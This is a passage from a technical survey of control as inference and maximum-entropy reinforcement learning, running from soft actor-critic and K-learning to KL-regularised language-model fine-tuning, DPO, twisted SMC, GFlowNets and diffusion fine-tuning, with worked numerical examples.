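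In 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues reported that soft actor-critic outperformed the leading methods of the time on a range of simulated control tasks, in both final performance and the amount of experience needed. The tasks included a humanoid with 21 action dimensions, on which DDPG typically struggled. Results also varied little between random seeds, which was unusual for methods that reuse old data.

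The temperature remained a problem. Because only the ratio of reward to temperature matters, the right temperature depended on the scale of each task's rewards, and a poor choice could ruin performance. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), the designer instead chooses a target entropy $\bar H$, and the program adjusts the temperature to reach it. Murphy gives the quantity that the program minimises over $\lambda$ as

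$$J(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\lambda\,(\log \pi(a \mid s) + \bar H)\big].$$

The derivative of the temperature loss is the policy's average entropy minus the target entropy, so gradient descent raises the temperature when the policy is too predictable and lowers it when the policy is too random.

Suppose two actions have Q-values that differ by 3 and the target entropy is 0.325, which corresponds to choosing the better action with probability 0.9. The temperature settles at $3/\log 9 = 1.37$. If the designer multiplies the rewards by 10, the temperature settles at 13.7 and the policy stays the same. The method matches the average entropy over visited states to the target, so the policy can be nearly deterministic in some states and random in others.

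Haarnoja and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature during training largely removed the need to tune the method for each task. Changing the temperature also changes the target distribution. They used this version of the method to train a real four-legged robot to walk and a robotic hand to manipulate an object using camera images.

### Derivation and implementation

These benchmark results don't show that the inference derivation caused the improvement, because competing programs also differ in network size, policy family and many smaller choices. Hiroki Furuta and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They derived soft actor-critic and two other methods, MPO and AWR, from one control-as-inference objective, with some methods using expectation-maximisation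 and others minimising a KL divergence directly. They treated the remaining differences as implementation details and swapped them between the programs.

Performance often dropped sharply when an implementation detail didn't suit the algorithm. The best network size and the best way to keep actions within their limits depended on the type of algorithm. But layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, and a smoother activation function were critical for MPO and also improved soft actor-critic. Performance therefore can't be divided between the derivation and the implementation, since the value of each detail depends on the algorithm.

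Published code doesn't always follow its derivation either. In *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) examined TD-MPC2, which combines a learned model and policy with MPPI planning. Its developers reported using soft actor-critic to update the policy, but their public code leaves the entropy term out of the value estimate. The policy is therefore rewarded for its entropy in the current state but not for reaching states where it can be random later. Another program's code reverses the direction of the KL divergence given in its paper, which noticeably affects performance.

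Soft actor-critic is still a common starting point for new work. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) takes the version with a learned temperature as its baseline and re-examines how to estimate the Q-function.

Serra-Gomez and colleagues return to a reference policy, as in G-learning, but theirs is the action distribution produced by the MPPI planner, which changes during training. The learned policy maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from this distribution, and it also proposes actions to the planner. At $\lambda = 0$ the planner's distribution has no effect on the policy update, and at very large $\lambda$ the policy only imitates the planner. Earlier methods correspond to these two extremes. On difficult simulated control tasks, policies trained with intermediate values learned faster and performed better by the end of training than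 those trained at either extreme, and they succeeded on some tasks where both extremes failed. Because running the planner for every update would be slow, Serra-Gomez and colleagues also train a network to imitate it, which keeps outdated plans in the replay buffer from harming the policy.

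## What the inference view leaves out: unknown environments, 2018 to 2026

The soft Bellman equations assume that the rewards and transition probabilities are known. A learning agent has only estimates of them, and soft Q-learning treats its estimates as exact. How random its policy is depends on the temperature and the differences between estimated values, not on how much data the agent has. An action that averaged 0 over a thousand trials gets the same probability as an untried action with an expected reward of 0.

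The inference view does not distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which does not. O'Donoghue (2018) illustrates the difference with a biased coin in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*. An observer learns more about the bias from each flip, but the next flip remains just as random. Only epistemic uncertainty gives an agent a reason to explore. Levine lists "a natural exploration strategy based on entropy maximization" among the benefits of the inference view. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) reply in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that this strategy ignores epistemic uncertainty and can fail on very simple problems.

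### One unknown action

Their smallest example has one state, $N$ actions and one decision per episode. Action 1 always earns 1. Action 2 earns either 2 every time or $-2$ every time, and the agent initially considers both equally likely. Every other action earns $1-\varepsilon$. The agent can find out which environment it is in by trying action 2 once.

A Bayesian agent considers what it could learn from trying action 2. If action 2 is good, the agent gains 1 in every episode by using it instead of action 1, and if it is bad, the agent loses 3 only once. With even odds, trying action 2 is worthwhile if there are more than three episodes. The agent's regret, its shortfall from what a fully informed agent would earn, is then 0 if action 2 is good and 3 if it is bad, which averages 1.5.

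A soft policy uses only the expected reward of action 2, which is 0. With ten actions, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a uniform reference, it tries action 2 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{1/\lambda} + 8\,e^{0.999/\lambda}}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the agent tries action 2 with probability 0.039, or about once in 25 episodes, while 85 percent of its choices go to the eight actions that cannot be best. If it then finds that action 2 earns 2, it still picks that action only 23 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises that figure to 99.96 percent, but the agent then needs about 196,000 episodes on average to try action 2 for the first time. With a fixed temperature, the agent cannot both find the good action quickly and choose it reliably afterwards.

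### K-learning

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, avoids this problem. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts optimally for it. In the example, it tries action 2 half the time until it knows the answer, and its average regret is 2. But the method needs a lot of computation in large problems, because the agent has to maintain beliefs about the whole environment and solve a newly sampled one every episode.

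O'Donoghue's K-learning stays closer to the soft recursion. In its ideal form, an action's probability is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}\big],$$

where $Q$ is the ordinary optimal Q-value and the average is over the agent's beliefs about it. Soft Q-learning averages the unknown rewards first and exponentiates afterwards. In the example, the weight of action 2 changes from $e^0 = 1$ to $\tfrac12(e^{2/\lambda} + e^{-2/\lambda})$. Lowering the temperature now makes the agent more likely to try it.

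The quantity $\lambda \log \mathbb{E}[e^{Q/\lambda}]$ is a risk-seeking certainty equivalent. Exact conditioning applies the same formula to random transitions, where it overweights favorable outcomes that the controller cannot bring about. When the formula is applied instead to uncertainty about an action's value, the optimism corrects itself, because trying the action reveals that value.

Computing this average exactly is hard in long tasks, so O'Donoghue derives an upper bound that follows a backward recursion:

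$$K_t(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \frac{\sigma^2 + (T-t)^2}{2\lambda\,(n(s,a)+1)} + \sum_{s'} \bar p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s'),$$

$$V_t(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a e^{K_t(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\bar p$ are the agent's mean estimates of the rewards and transition probabilities, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $\sigma$ bounds its initial uncertainty about the reward. The term $(T-t)^2$ accounts for uncertainty about the transitions when average rewards lie between 0 and 1. Apart from the bonus in the middle, this is the fixed-dynamics recursion. K-learning is therefore risk-neutral about randomness in the environment and risk-seeking only about what the agent doesn't know. The bonus also enters the values of earlier states, so the agent will plan a long route to a state it knows little about.

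The temperature is no longer a free setting. The agent can lower it on a fixed schedule or choose the value that gives the tightest bound on the starting state's value. In the ten-action example, the second rule gives $\lambda = 0.20$. Trying action 2 removes all uncertainty, so the best temperature is then zero and the agent always picks the better action.

| Method | Action 1 | Action 2 | Eight others | Average regret |
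| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes-optimal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| K-learning | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 1.57 |
| Soft policy, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.85 | grows without limit |

The probabilities are for the first episode. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the true probability that it is best. K-learning's probabilities are far from the true ones here, but it still explores well. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the K-learning policy, multiplied by $\lambda$, is at most the amount by which $V$ exceeds the expected optimal value. K-learning therefore gives a nonzero probability to every action that might be best.

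For long tasks, O'Donoghue proves that K-learning's average regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so the loss per step shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes that the agent's prior beliefs have a suitable form and that the environment is drawn from them.

### Longer chains

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested the methods on DeepSea, an $N \times N$ grid in which the agent starts at the top left and falls one row per step, moving left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner, which the agent reaches only by moving right at every step. Random moves succeed about once in $2^N$ episodes, or about once in a million for $N = 20$. Soft Q-learning's learning time grew exponentially with the size of the grid, while K-learning and Thompson sampling could still solve large grids.

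The pattern was the same with neural networks, where groups of networks with different predictions represented the agent's beliefs. On a wider set of benchmark tasks, K-learning and the Thompson-style method scored about equally, and soft Q-learning did markedly worse on exploration. Soft Q-learning also did worse on some basic tasks, which O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute to the relatively high temperature that worked best for it on DeepSea. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) later defined the risk-seeking values for any given policy, so an agent can use them to improve the policy directly.

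### The probability of an optimal visit

If the optimality variables are to represent whether actions are optimal, their probabilities should come from the agent's beliefs. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) defines the quantity to infer as the probability that the optimal policy visits a given state and takes a given action there.

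Their example shows why the visit has to be part of the definition. An agent moves along a chain of states toward a final reward that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal odds. Each step carries a tiny penalty, and the agent can leave at any time without one. Only two plans can be optimal, leaving at once or going all the way, so the probability that continuing is the best action is 0.5 in every state. An agent that uses these probabilities separately in each state almost never reaches the end, and neither does soft Q-learning, which works from an expected final reward of 0. For a chain of 20 states, both need about half a million episodes to get there.

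Conditioning on the visit fixes this. The optimal policy reaches the second state only if the final reward is $+1$, so an agent that gets there should continue with probability 1. It needs two episodes on average. Thompson sampling does the same by keeping one sampled environment for the whole episode. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that its average visit frequencies equal the optimal-visit probabilities.

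Computing these probabilities directly is usually infeasible, so they propose an approximation called VAPOR. Write $d_t(s,a)$ for how often a policy visits a state and takes an action at step $t$. VAPOR maximises

$$\sum_{t,s,a} d_t(s,a)\Big[\bar r(s,a) + \sigma(s,a)\sqrt{-2\log d_t(s,a)}\,\Big],$$

where $\sigma(s,a)$ is now the current uncertainty about that reward. The square root comes from a bound on selection. Learning that a pair belongs to the optimal policy is good news about its reward, and the less probable the event, the better the news can be. The same term equals the minimum over $\lambda$ of $\sigma^2/2\lambda - \lambda \log d$, an optimism bonus plus an entropy bonus. Every state-action pair thus gets its own temperature, which falls to zero as the agent learns that pair's reward. K-learning is nearly the special case in which all the temperatures must be equal.

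Tarbouriech and colleagues report that VAPOR goes straight to the end of the chain in the first episode, but this depends on how the final state is defined. If that state has a single action, the objective is largest when the agent sets out with probability $e^{-1/2} = 0.61$, which is still far better than soft Q-learning.

VAPOR has a regret guarantee of the same order as those for K-learning and Thompson sampling, and it learned DeepSea faster than both as the grid grew. A simplified version for neural networks gives each action an uncertainty bonus and weights the policy's entropy by the same uncertainty. On 57 Atari games, it needed about half as many frames to reach the peak score of an otherwise identical agent, and about two thirds as many to reach that of the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus. These comparisons show that weighting entropy by uncertainty helps, but they don't show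 how the method compares with other exploration methods on Atari.

### What survives the criticism

Defenders can reply that control as inference is a way to compute and regularise policies and was never a full theory of learning. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept much of this. They write that soft algorithms can do extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck, and are easy to implement and combine with neural networks. They also accept treating the "probabilities" as dummy variables in a calculation, as long as nobody interprets them as the probability that an action is best.

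On this reading, the variational identity, the two recursions and the convergence proofs still hold whatever the agent knows, because they all concern a fully specified problem. The practical benefits seen with G-learning and soft Q-learning, such as less bias from noisy estimates and better starting points for new tasks, do not depend on the stronger interpretation. But maximising entropy is not a good exploration strategy in general. It works when random variation finds a reward reasonably often, as in the maze with two passages, and fails when only one long sequence of actions leads to a reward.

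The recursion can also handle an unknown environment if the state includes the agent's beliefs. In the ten-action example at $\lambda = 0.1$ with ten episodes left, trying action 2 can be modeled as a random transition to a state in which the agent knows the answer. The fixed-dynamics recursion then gives action 2 a probability of 0.98, compared with five in a million under the soft policy computed from average rewards. The error therefore comes from replacing unknown quantities with their averages before planning. But the number of possible belief states grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and O'Donoghue and colleagues warn that approximations with too little computing time can fail badly. K-learning and VAPOR avoid this calculation.

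### Inference over whole policies

In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) drops the optimality variables and infers the policy itself. Each deterministic policy $\pi$ gets a probability proportional to $e^{J(\pi)/\lambda}$, where $J(\pi)$ is its expected total reward and $\lambda$ is the temperature. The most probable policy is therefore the ordinary optimal one at any temperature. An action's probability in a state is the total probability of the policies that choose it there.

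Random transitions do not make policy inference optimistic, because it averages the cost over random outcomes before taking the exponential. For the safe and risky actions, whose average costs are 3 and 9, policy inference gives the risky action a probability of 0.0025, the same as the fixed-dynamics solution.

The two methods differ when the agent can return to a state. In one of Tolpin's examples, action 2 earns 1 and ends the task, while action 1 earns nothing and returns to the same state half the time. Policy inference gives action 2 a probability of 0.73, because the only alternative is a policy that always takes action 1. Maximum-entropy control gives it 0.55, because returning lets the agent choose again and receive another entropy bonus.

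Under random dynamics, the exact formula for policy inference also has the drawback of making an agent least reliable in rare situations, including emergencies. Suppose an agent has a one in ten chance of reaching a state where it must choose between two actions whose rewards differ by 3. The better action adds only 0.3 to a policy's expected reward, so at $\lambda = 1$ the agent chooses it with probability 0.57, compared with 0.95 under the fixed-dynamics policy.

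Tolpin compared an approximate version of policy inference with soft actor-critic. In grid worlds, soft actor-critic sometimes moved into walls, which adds entropy and loses little reward. Policy inference avoided this because a policy that always pushes into a wall gets stuck. In blackjack at temperature 1, the average returns were $-0.19$ for policy inference and $-0.32$ for soft actor-critic, against an optimum of $-0.06$. At its lowest temperature, soft actor-critic returned $-0.08$. On one route-planning task with flat tyres, policy inference succeeded 47 percent of the time, and 57 percent after Tolpin divided the rewards by five, which in effect raises the temperature. That should not improve an exact answer, so the approximation was probably poor when the distribution was sharply peaked. Tolpin presents the tests as a comparison of objectives, not a contest. The method also needs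 a simulator of the environment. Its probabilities express uncertain preferences among policies, and it does not specify how an agent should explore.

### Conditioning on actual success

Russo keeps the conditioning but replaces the invented variable with a real event, such as a correct answer or a finished task. The update is then Dayan and Hinton's rule with each action's success rate as its reward, so it has no exponential or temperature. Russo proves that the new policy solves a trust-region problem: it makes the largest estimated improvement possible without moving too far from the old policy. Distance here is the chi-squared divergence, the average under the old policy of the squared difference between 1 and the ratio of new to old action probabilities. The data determine the permitted distance, which depends on how much the old policy's choice of action affects success.

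The method can therefore improve a policy very little in one update. If two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505 and the old policy picks them equally often, the new policy picks the better action with probability 0.505. This closes 1 percent of the gap in success probability between the old policy and the best one.

With random dynamics, a lucky outcome counts only in proportion to its true probability, so Russo's guarantee that the success rate never falls still holds. Graded rewards keep this guarantee only if they are converted faithfully into success labels. Russo scales them to between 0 and 1 and labels each trajectory a success with that probability. This conversion favours the safe action over the risky one. Many practitioners instead count every trajectory whose reward is above some threshold as a success. If only a cost of 0 counts, the safe action never succeeds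 and the new policy always chooses the risky action. In Russo's simulation with 100 actions, moderately high thresholds improved the average reward more than faithful labels did, but very high ones selected erratic actions and made it worse.

Success conditioning does not solve the exploration problem either. If the old policy never takes an action, its probability stays at zero, and the probability of a rare action rises slowly. If the old policy takes an action one time in a million, a chi-squared limit of 1 allows the new probability to reach about 0.001, while a KL limit of 1 allows about 0.095. Russo notes that repeated rounds could stall if the policy settles on poor actions, and suggests adding exploration when collecting data.

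## Rediscovery in language models and other generative models, 2017 to 2026

Generating text with a language model can be treated as a control problem. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each action simply adds its token to the text, so the dynamics are known and deterministic, and exact conditioning gives the same policy as the fixed-dynamics solution. The reference policy is the pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token. Developers then fine-tune this model to earn a higher reward, such as a human rating or a point for each correct answer.

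### The target and the next-token rule

KL-regularised fine-tuning maximises the expected reward $r(x,y)$ of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the pretrained model. By the variational identity, the best distribution over whole responses is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

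Nobody can add up $Z(x)$ term by term, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. The backward recursion turns the target into a rule for single tokens. Let $z(s)$ be the expected value of $e^{r/\lambda}$ when the pretrained model completes the text $s$, and write $sa$ for the text with token $a$ added. For a finished response $z = e^{r/\lambda}$, and before that

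$$z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, z(sa), \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \frac{z(sa)}{z(s)}.$$

Suppose a pretrained model answers a puzzle in two tokens. The first token starts a guess with probability 0.8 or a worked solution with probability 0.2. The second gives the answer, which is right with probability 0.1 after a guess and 0.9 after a worked solution. A right answer has reward 2, a wrong one has reward 0, and the temperature is 1. Then $z$ is 1.639 after a guess, 6.750 after a worked solution and 2.661 at the start. The fine-tuned model starts a worked solution $0.2 \times 6.750 / 2.661 = 51$ percent of the time, and the share of right answers rises from 26 to 72 percent.

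*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves the next-token rule for models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the reward adds up along the text. Its recursion multiplies $z$ at each step by a matrix whose entries are transition probabilities times $e^{r/\lambda}$. Howard and Matheson used the same kind of matrix in 1972 to evaluate a fixed policy. Far from the end of a long text, the rule stops changing from one step to the next.

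They also compare the target with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the pretrained model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the KL budget is $\delta$ per token and $n = e^{m\delta}$ for a text of $m$ tokens, the per-token divergence between the two distributions goes to zero as the text gets longer. At $\delta = 0.1$ and 100 tokens, $n$ is about 22,000. The theorem still allows the total divergence to grow, but more slowly than the length of the text.

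### From melodies to human ratings

In *Sequence Tutor*, an early paper on fine-tuning a neural sequence model with this penalty, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took the penalty directly from control theory. They cite Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik for KL control and describe Ziebart's method as the special case with a flat prior. They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, kept a frozen copy as the reference policy and rewarded a second copy for following rules of music theory. Their recursion is the one above, written in logarithms, and they tried both Psi-learning and G-learning on it. A third version used ordinary Q-learning, with the log-probability under the frozen copy added to the reward.

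In the original network's melodies, 63 percent of notes belonged to excessively repeated runs, and fine-tuning cut this to almost zero. The share of notes in a motif rose from 6 percent to around 70 percent or more. In a listening test with 192 ratings, people preferred the melodies from all three fine-tuned versions to those from the original network.

The test is weak evidence about whether the soft recursion helps, because listeners rated the Q-learning version, which has no entropy term, about as highly as Psi-learning. G-learning has the same exact solution as Psi-learning but did worse, with 29 percent of its notes out of key, so the difference must come from how the networks learned. All the versions also used a discount factor of 0.5, which shrinks a reward ten notes ahead to about a thousandth of its value, so none was trained toward the undiscounted target.

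A second experiment, on molecules written as strings of characters, showed the danger of an imperfect reward. The network could score well by writing a single nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbon atoms, so Jaques and colleagues added penalties for both. With these penalties, the share of valid molecules rose from 30 to 36 percent, but a measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty from Jaques and colleagues to a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Their reward came from a second network, trained on people's choices among four continuations of a text. They used the penalty because it acts as an entropy bonus, keeps the text within the range where the reward network is reliable, and preserves coherence when raters judge only style. In some runs they adjusted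 the temperature to hold the divergence at a chosen level, much as soft actor-critic adjusts its temperature to reach a chosen entropy.

They stated the exponential form of the optimal policy and used it to check their training. With a known reward, they drew many continuations from the pretrained model and weighted them by $e^{r/\lambda}$ to estimate the best possible reward at each level of divergence from that model. After two million training continuations, their policy was still well short of that optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. The check is practical only at small divergences, because the number of samples it needs grows roughly exponentially with the divergence. A divergence of 10, which they used for one task, would require on the order of 22,000 continuations per prompt.

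With 5,000 human comparisons, raters preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations 88 percent of the time when asked for positive sentiment and 86 percent when asked for vivid description. Summarization went less well because the model learned to copy whole sentences, which made up 98 percent of its output on news articles. Raters still preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84 percent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The KL penalty couldn't correct this, because the reward network had learned the same shortcut from the raters' comparisons.

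Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley explained the connection with inference in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). They treat the pretrained model as a prior, condition on an optimality variable and show that the variational bound is the fine-tuning objective. They credit the framework to Levine. Another paper led by Korbak, *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), also cites Kappen, Gómez and Opper.

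Dymetman, a co-author of that second paper, later wrote that research on language models had largely rediscovered the results of Todorov, Kappen and Ziebart independently. This claim is too strong for the penalty, which reached language models through Jaques and colleagues, who knew the control literature well. It is more accurate for the closed-form optimum, which several groups derived again and put to new uses.

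### Preferences without a normaliser

Ziegler and colleagues first fitted a reward network to human choices and then optimised a policy for the learned reward. They modelled the probability that a person chooses option $b$ as $e^{r_b}/\sum_i e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the network's reward for option $i$. McFadden and Rust had derived the same formula from hidden Gumbel bonuses. With two options it becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

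*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) merges the two stages, using the fact that the target can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

If a rater prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for the same prompt, both rewards contain the same term $\lambda \log Z(x)$, which cancels in the difference. With $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, the probability of that preference is

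$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Training replaces $\pi^*$ with the trainable model and minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over recorded comparisons. It needs no reward network and generates no text. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

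The temperature determines how far a preference moves the model. If the model doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the formula gives the preference a probability of 0.8 at $\lambda = 1$ but only 0.535 at $\lambda = 0.1$. For the formula to give 0.8 at $\lambda = 0.1$, the model would have to change the odds between the two responses by a factor of about a million.

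Removing $Z$ also removes a constraint on the absolute probabilities of the responses. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses, so it can decrease even if both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to responses that nobody has rated.

Direct preference optimisation treats a response as a single action, but a token-level reading exists too. In *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can read the trained model's logits, the scores it converts into token probabilities, as a soft Q-function. Since adding a token is deterministic, the optimal policy satisfies

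$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(sa) - V(s), \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log z(s).$$

The formula for $V$ applies to unfinished text. The reward comes with the last token, so $V = 0$ for a finished response. The log-ratios are therefore the true rewards after potential-based shaping. When the log-ratios are summed over a response, the soft values cancel except at the start, which leaves the total reward minus $\lambda \log Z$. The table shows this for the puzzle.

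| Response | Pretrained probability | Target probability | Log-ratio, first token | Log-ratio, second token | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess, right | 0.08 | 0.222 | −0.485 | 1.506 | 1.021 |
| Guess, wrong | 0.72 | 0.271 | −0.485 | −0.494 | −0.979 |
| Working, right | 0.18 | 0.500 | 0.931 | 0.090 | 1.021 |
| Working, wrong | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.931 | −1.910 | −0.979 |

Both right answers have the same sum, which exceeds the sum for wrong answers by 2, the difference in reward. The way the sum is split between the tokens assigns credit. Most of the credit goes to the decision to work if the model works first, because a right answer is then likely, and to the second token if the model guesses, because that token was right by luck. These numbers assume that the model has reached its target exactly, so in practice the token-level credit is accurate only to the extent that the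 model fits the target.

### Estimating the message for guided sampling

One can also leave the pretrained model unchanged and learn the message $z$ separately, as Stephen Zhao, Rob Brekelmans and colleagues did in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024). Sequential Monte Carlo, an older family of methods, keeps many partial sequences at once. A "twist" is a learned function $\psi(s)$ that estimates $z(s)$ for unfinished text.

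The sampler extends each draft by one token, drawn from some proposal $q$, and gives the draft the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{q(a \mid s)} \cdot \frac{\psi(sa)}{\psi(s)}.$$

It then redraws the whole set of drafts in proportion to their weights, which copies promising drafts and drops poor ones. In the puzzle, with the pretrained model as the proposal and a perfect twist, about 200 of 1,000 drafts begin with working. Each of these has a weight of 2.54, and each draft that guesses has a weight of 0.62. After the redraw, about 507 drafts begin with working, which matches the target.

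A bad twist wastes samples but doesn't change the answer in the limit of many drafts, because each $\psi$ in a numerator cancels with the one in the next denominator and the last step uses the true $e^{r/\lambda}$. If the proposal is the exact next-token rule and the twist is perfect, every weight is 1 and redrawing is unnecessary.

The weights also give an unbiased estimate of $Z$, whose logarithm underestimates $\log Z$ on average. Running the sampler with one exact sample from the target among the drafts gives an estimate of $\log Z$ that is too high on average. Zhao and colleagues use the two bounds to measure how far a fine-tuned model is from its target, which can't be determined from the training reward alone.

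In December 2025, Mathieu Blondel and colleagues used the recursion to relate two kinds of model, in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. An energy-based model gives each complete response a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of the score. Suppose the score is a sum of terms $r(s,a)$, one per token. A next-token model with logits $q(s,a)$ defines the same distribution if

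$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(sa), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{q(s,a)},$$

with $V = 0$ for a finished response. This is the soft Bellman equation at temperature 1 with no reference policy. Given the logits, one can recover each score by subtracting $V(sa)$, which takes one more evaluation of the network. Going from scores to logits requires a sum over all continuations. The result answers an objection to next-token prediction, that a model which picks one token at a time can't plan ahead. Its logits can contain all the relevant information about the future, although the equivalence doesn't guarantee that training will find such logits.

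### Several ways to build one object

A response has only one order of tokens, but a chemist can often assemble a molecule in several orders. A soft policy therefore oversamples molecules that can be assembled in many orders, as in Deleu and colleagues' example. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced generative flow networks in 2021 to sample finished objects $x$ in proportion to $e^{r(x)/\lambda}$, regardless of how many ways there are to build them.

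The correction uses a backward policy $P_B(s_t \mid s_{t+1})$, which takes an object apart one step at a time. Nikolay Malkin and colleagues proposed a condition called trajectory balance in 2022. For every path from the empty start to a finished object $x$, it requires

$$Z \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = e^{r(x)/\lambda} \prod_t P_B(s_t \mid s_{t+1}).$$

Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides and learns $Z$ along with the policy. If the condition holds for every path, the policy builds $x$ with probability $e^{r(x)/\lambda}/Z$. This follows from summing the condition over all paths that end in $x$. Taking an object apart always leads back to the start, so the backward probabilities of those paths sum to 1.

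Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda \log Z = r(x) + \lambda \sum_t \log P_B(s_t \mid s_{t+1}) - \lambda \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

This is Nachum and colleagues' path consistency equation for a complete trajectory, with no discount or reference policy and with $\lambda \log P_B$ added to the reward at each step. The soft value of the initial state is $\lambda \log Z$. Daniil Tiapkin and colleagues (2023) and Deleu and colleagues (2024) worked out this equivalence and extended it to other training objectives. For text, each state has only one possible predecessor, so $P_B = 1$ and the added term is zero.

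In Deleu and colleagues' example, only the first of the three molecules has two assembly orders. Suppose all three have equal rewards. If the backward policy chooses evenly between the two orders, each of those paths counts half, and every molecule appears a third of the time. If the backward policy split them 90 to 10 instead, every molecule would still appear a third of the time, and only how often the network uses each order would change.

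### The starting noise in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. The state is the partly denoised image and the time, and the pretrained process is the reference. Fine-tuning adds a control to the drift, and the KL penalty becomes a quadratic control cost, so the problem belongs to Kappen's linear class. *Doob, Girsanov and Bellman* (2024) derives the solution for a process with a fixed starting point, where the optimal control follows the gradient of $\log z$.

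An image generator starts from a random point $x_0$ instead, which introduces a bias because the control acts only after the start and can't change the distribution of the starting noise. From a given start, the optimal process multiplies the probability of each path by $e^{r/\lambda}/z(x_0)$, whereas the target distribution requires the factor $e^{r/\lambda}/Z$, with the same $Z$ for every start. Images from favourable starts, where $z(x_0)$ is above average, therefore appear too rarely.

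For example, suppose a generator produces images of two kinds, A and B. Half of its starting points lean toward A and half toward B, and the pretrained process produces the kind that the start leans toward 90% of the time. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the temperature is 1. The target probability of A is then $e/(1+e) = 0.731$. After optimal fine-tuning, the model produces A with probability 0.961 from a start that leans toward A and 0.232 from one that leans toward B. The average is 0.596, and more training can't raise it toward the target.

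One remedy is to learn a new distribution for the starting noise too. Carles Domingo-Enrich and colleagues found a simpler remedy in *Adjoint Matching* (2024). They choose the noise added during generation so that the finished image is independent of the starting noise. Then $z(x_0)$ equals $Z$ for every start, and the bias disappears. In the example, such a process would produce A 50% of the time from either start before fine-tuning and 73.1% of the time afterwards.

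This freedom exists because one can add noise to the process and correct the drift so that the distribution of images at each time stays the same. Consider a model whose state at time $t$ mixes a proportion $t$ of the image with a proportion $1-t$ of the starting noise. The added noise must have variance $2(1-t)/t$ per unit of time, which grows without limit near the start. In one dimension with standard normal data, the influence of the value at a tiny time $\varepsilon$ shrinks to about $\varepsilon/t$ by a later small time $t$. This goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, so the later state is independent of the starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a model fine-tuned with this schedule can then generate images with a different one, including the usual schedule without added noise.

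### Stale data and random tools

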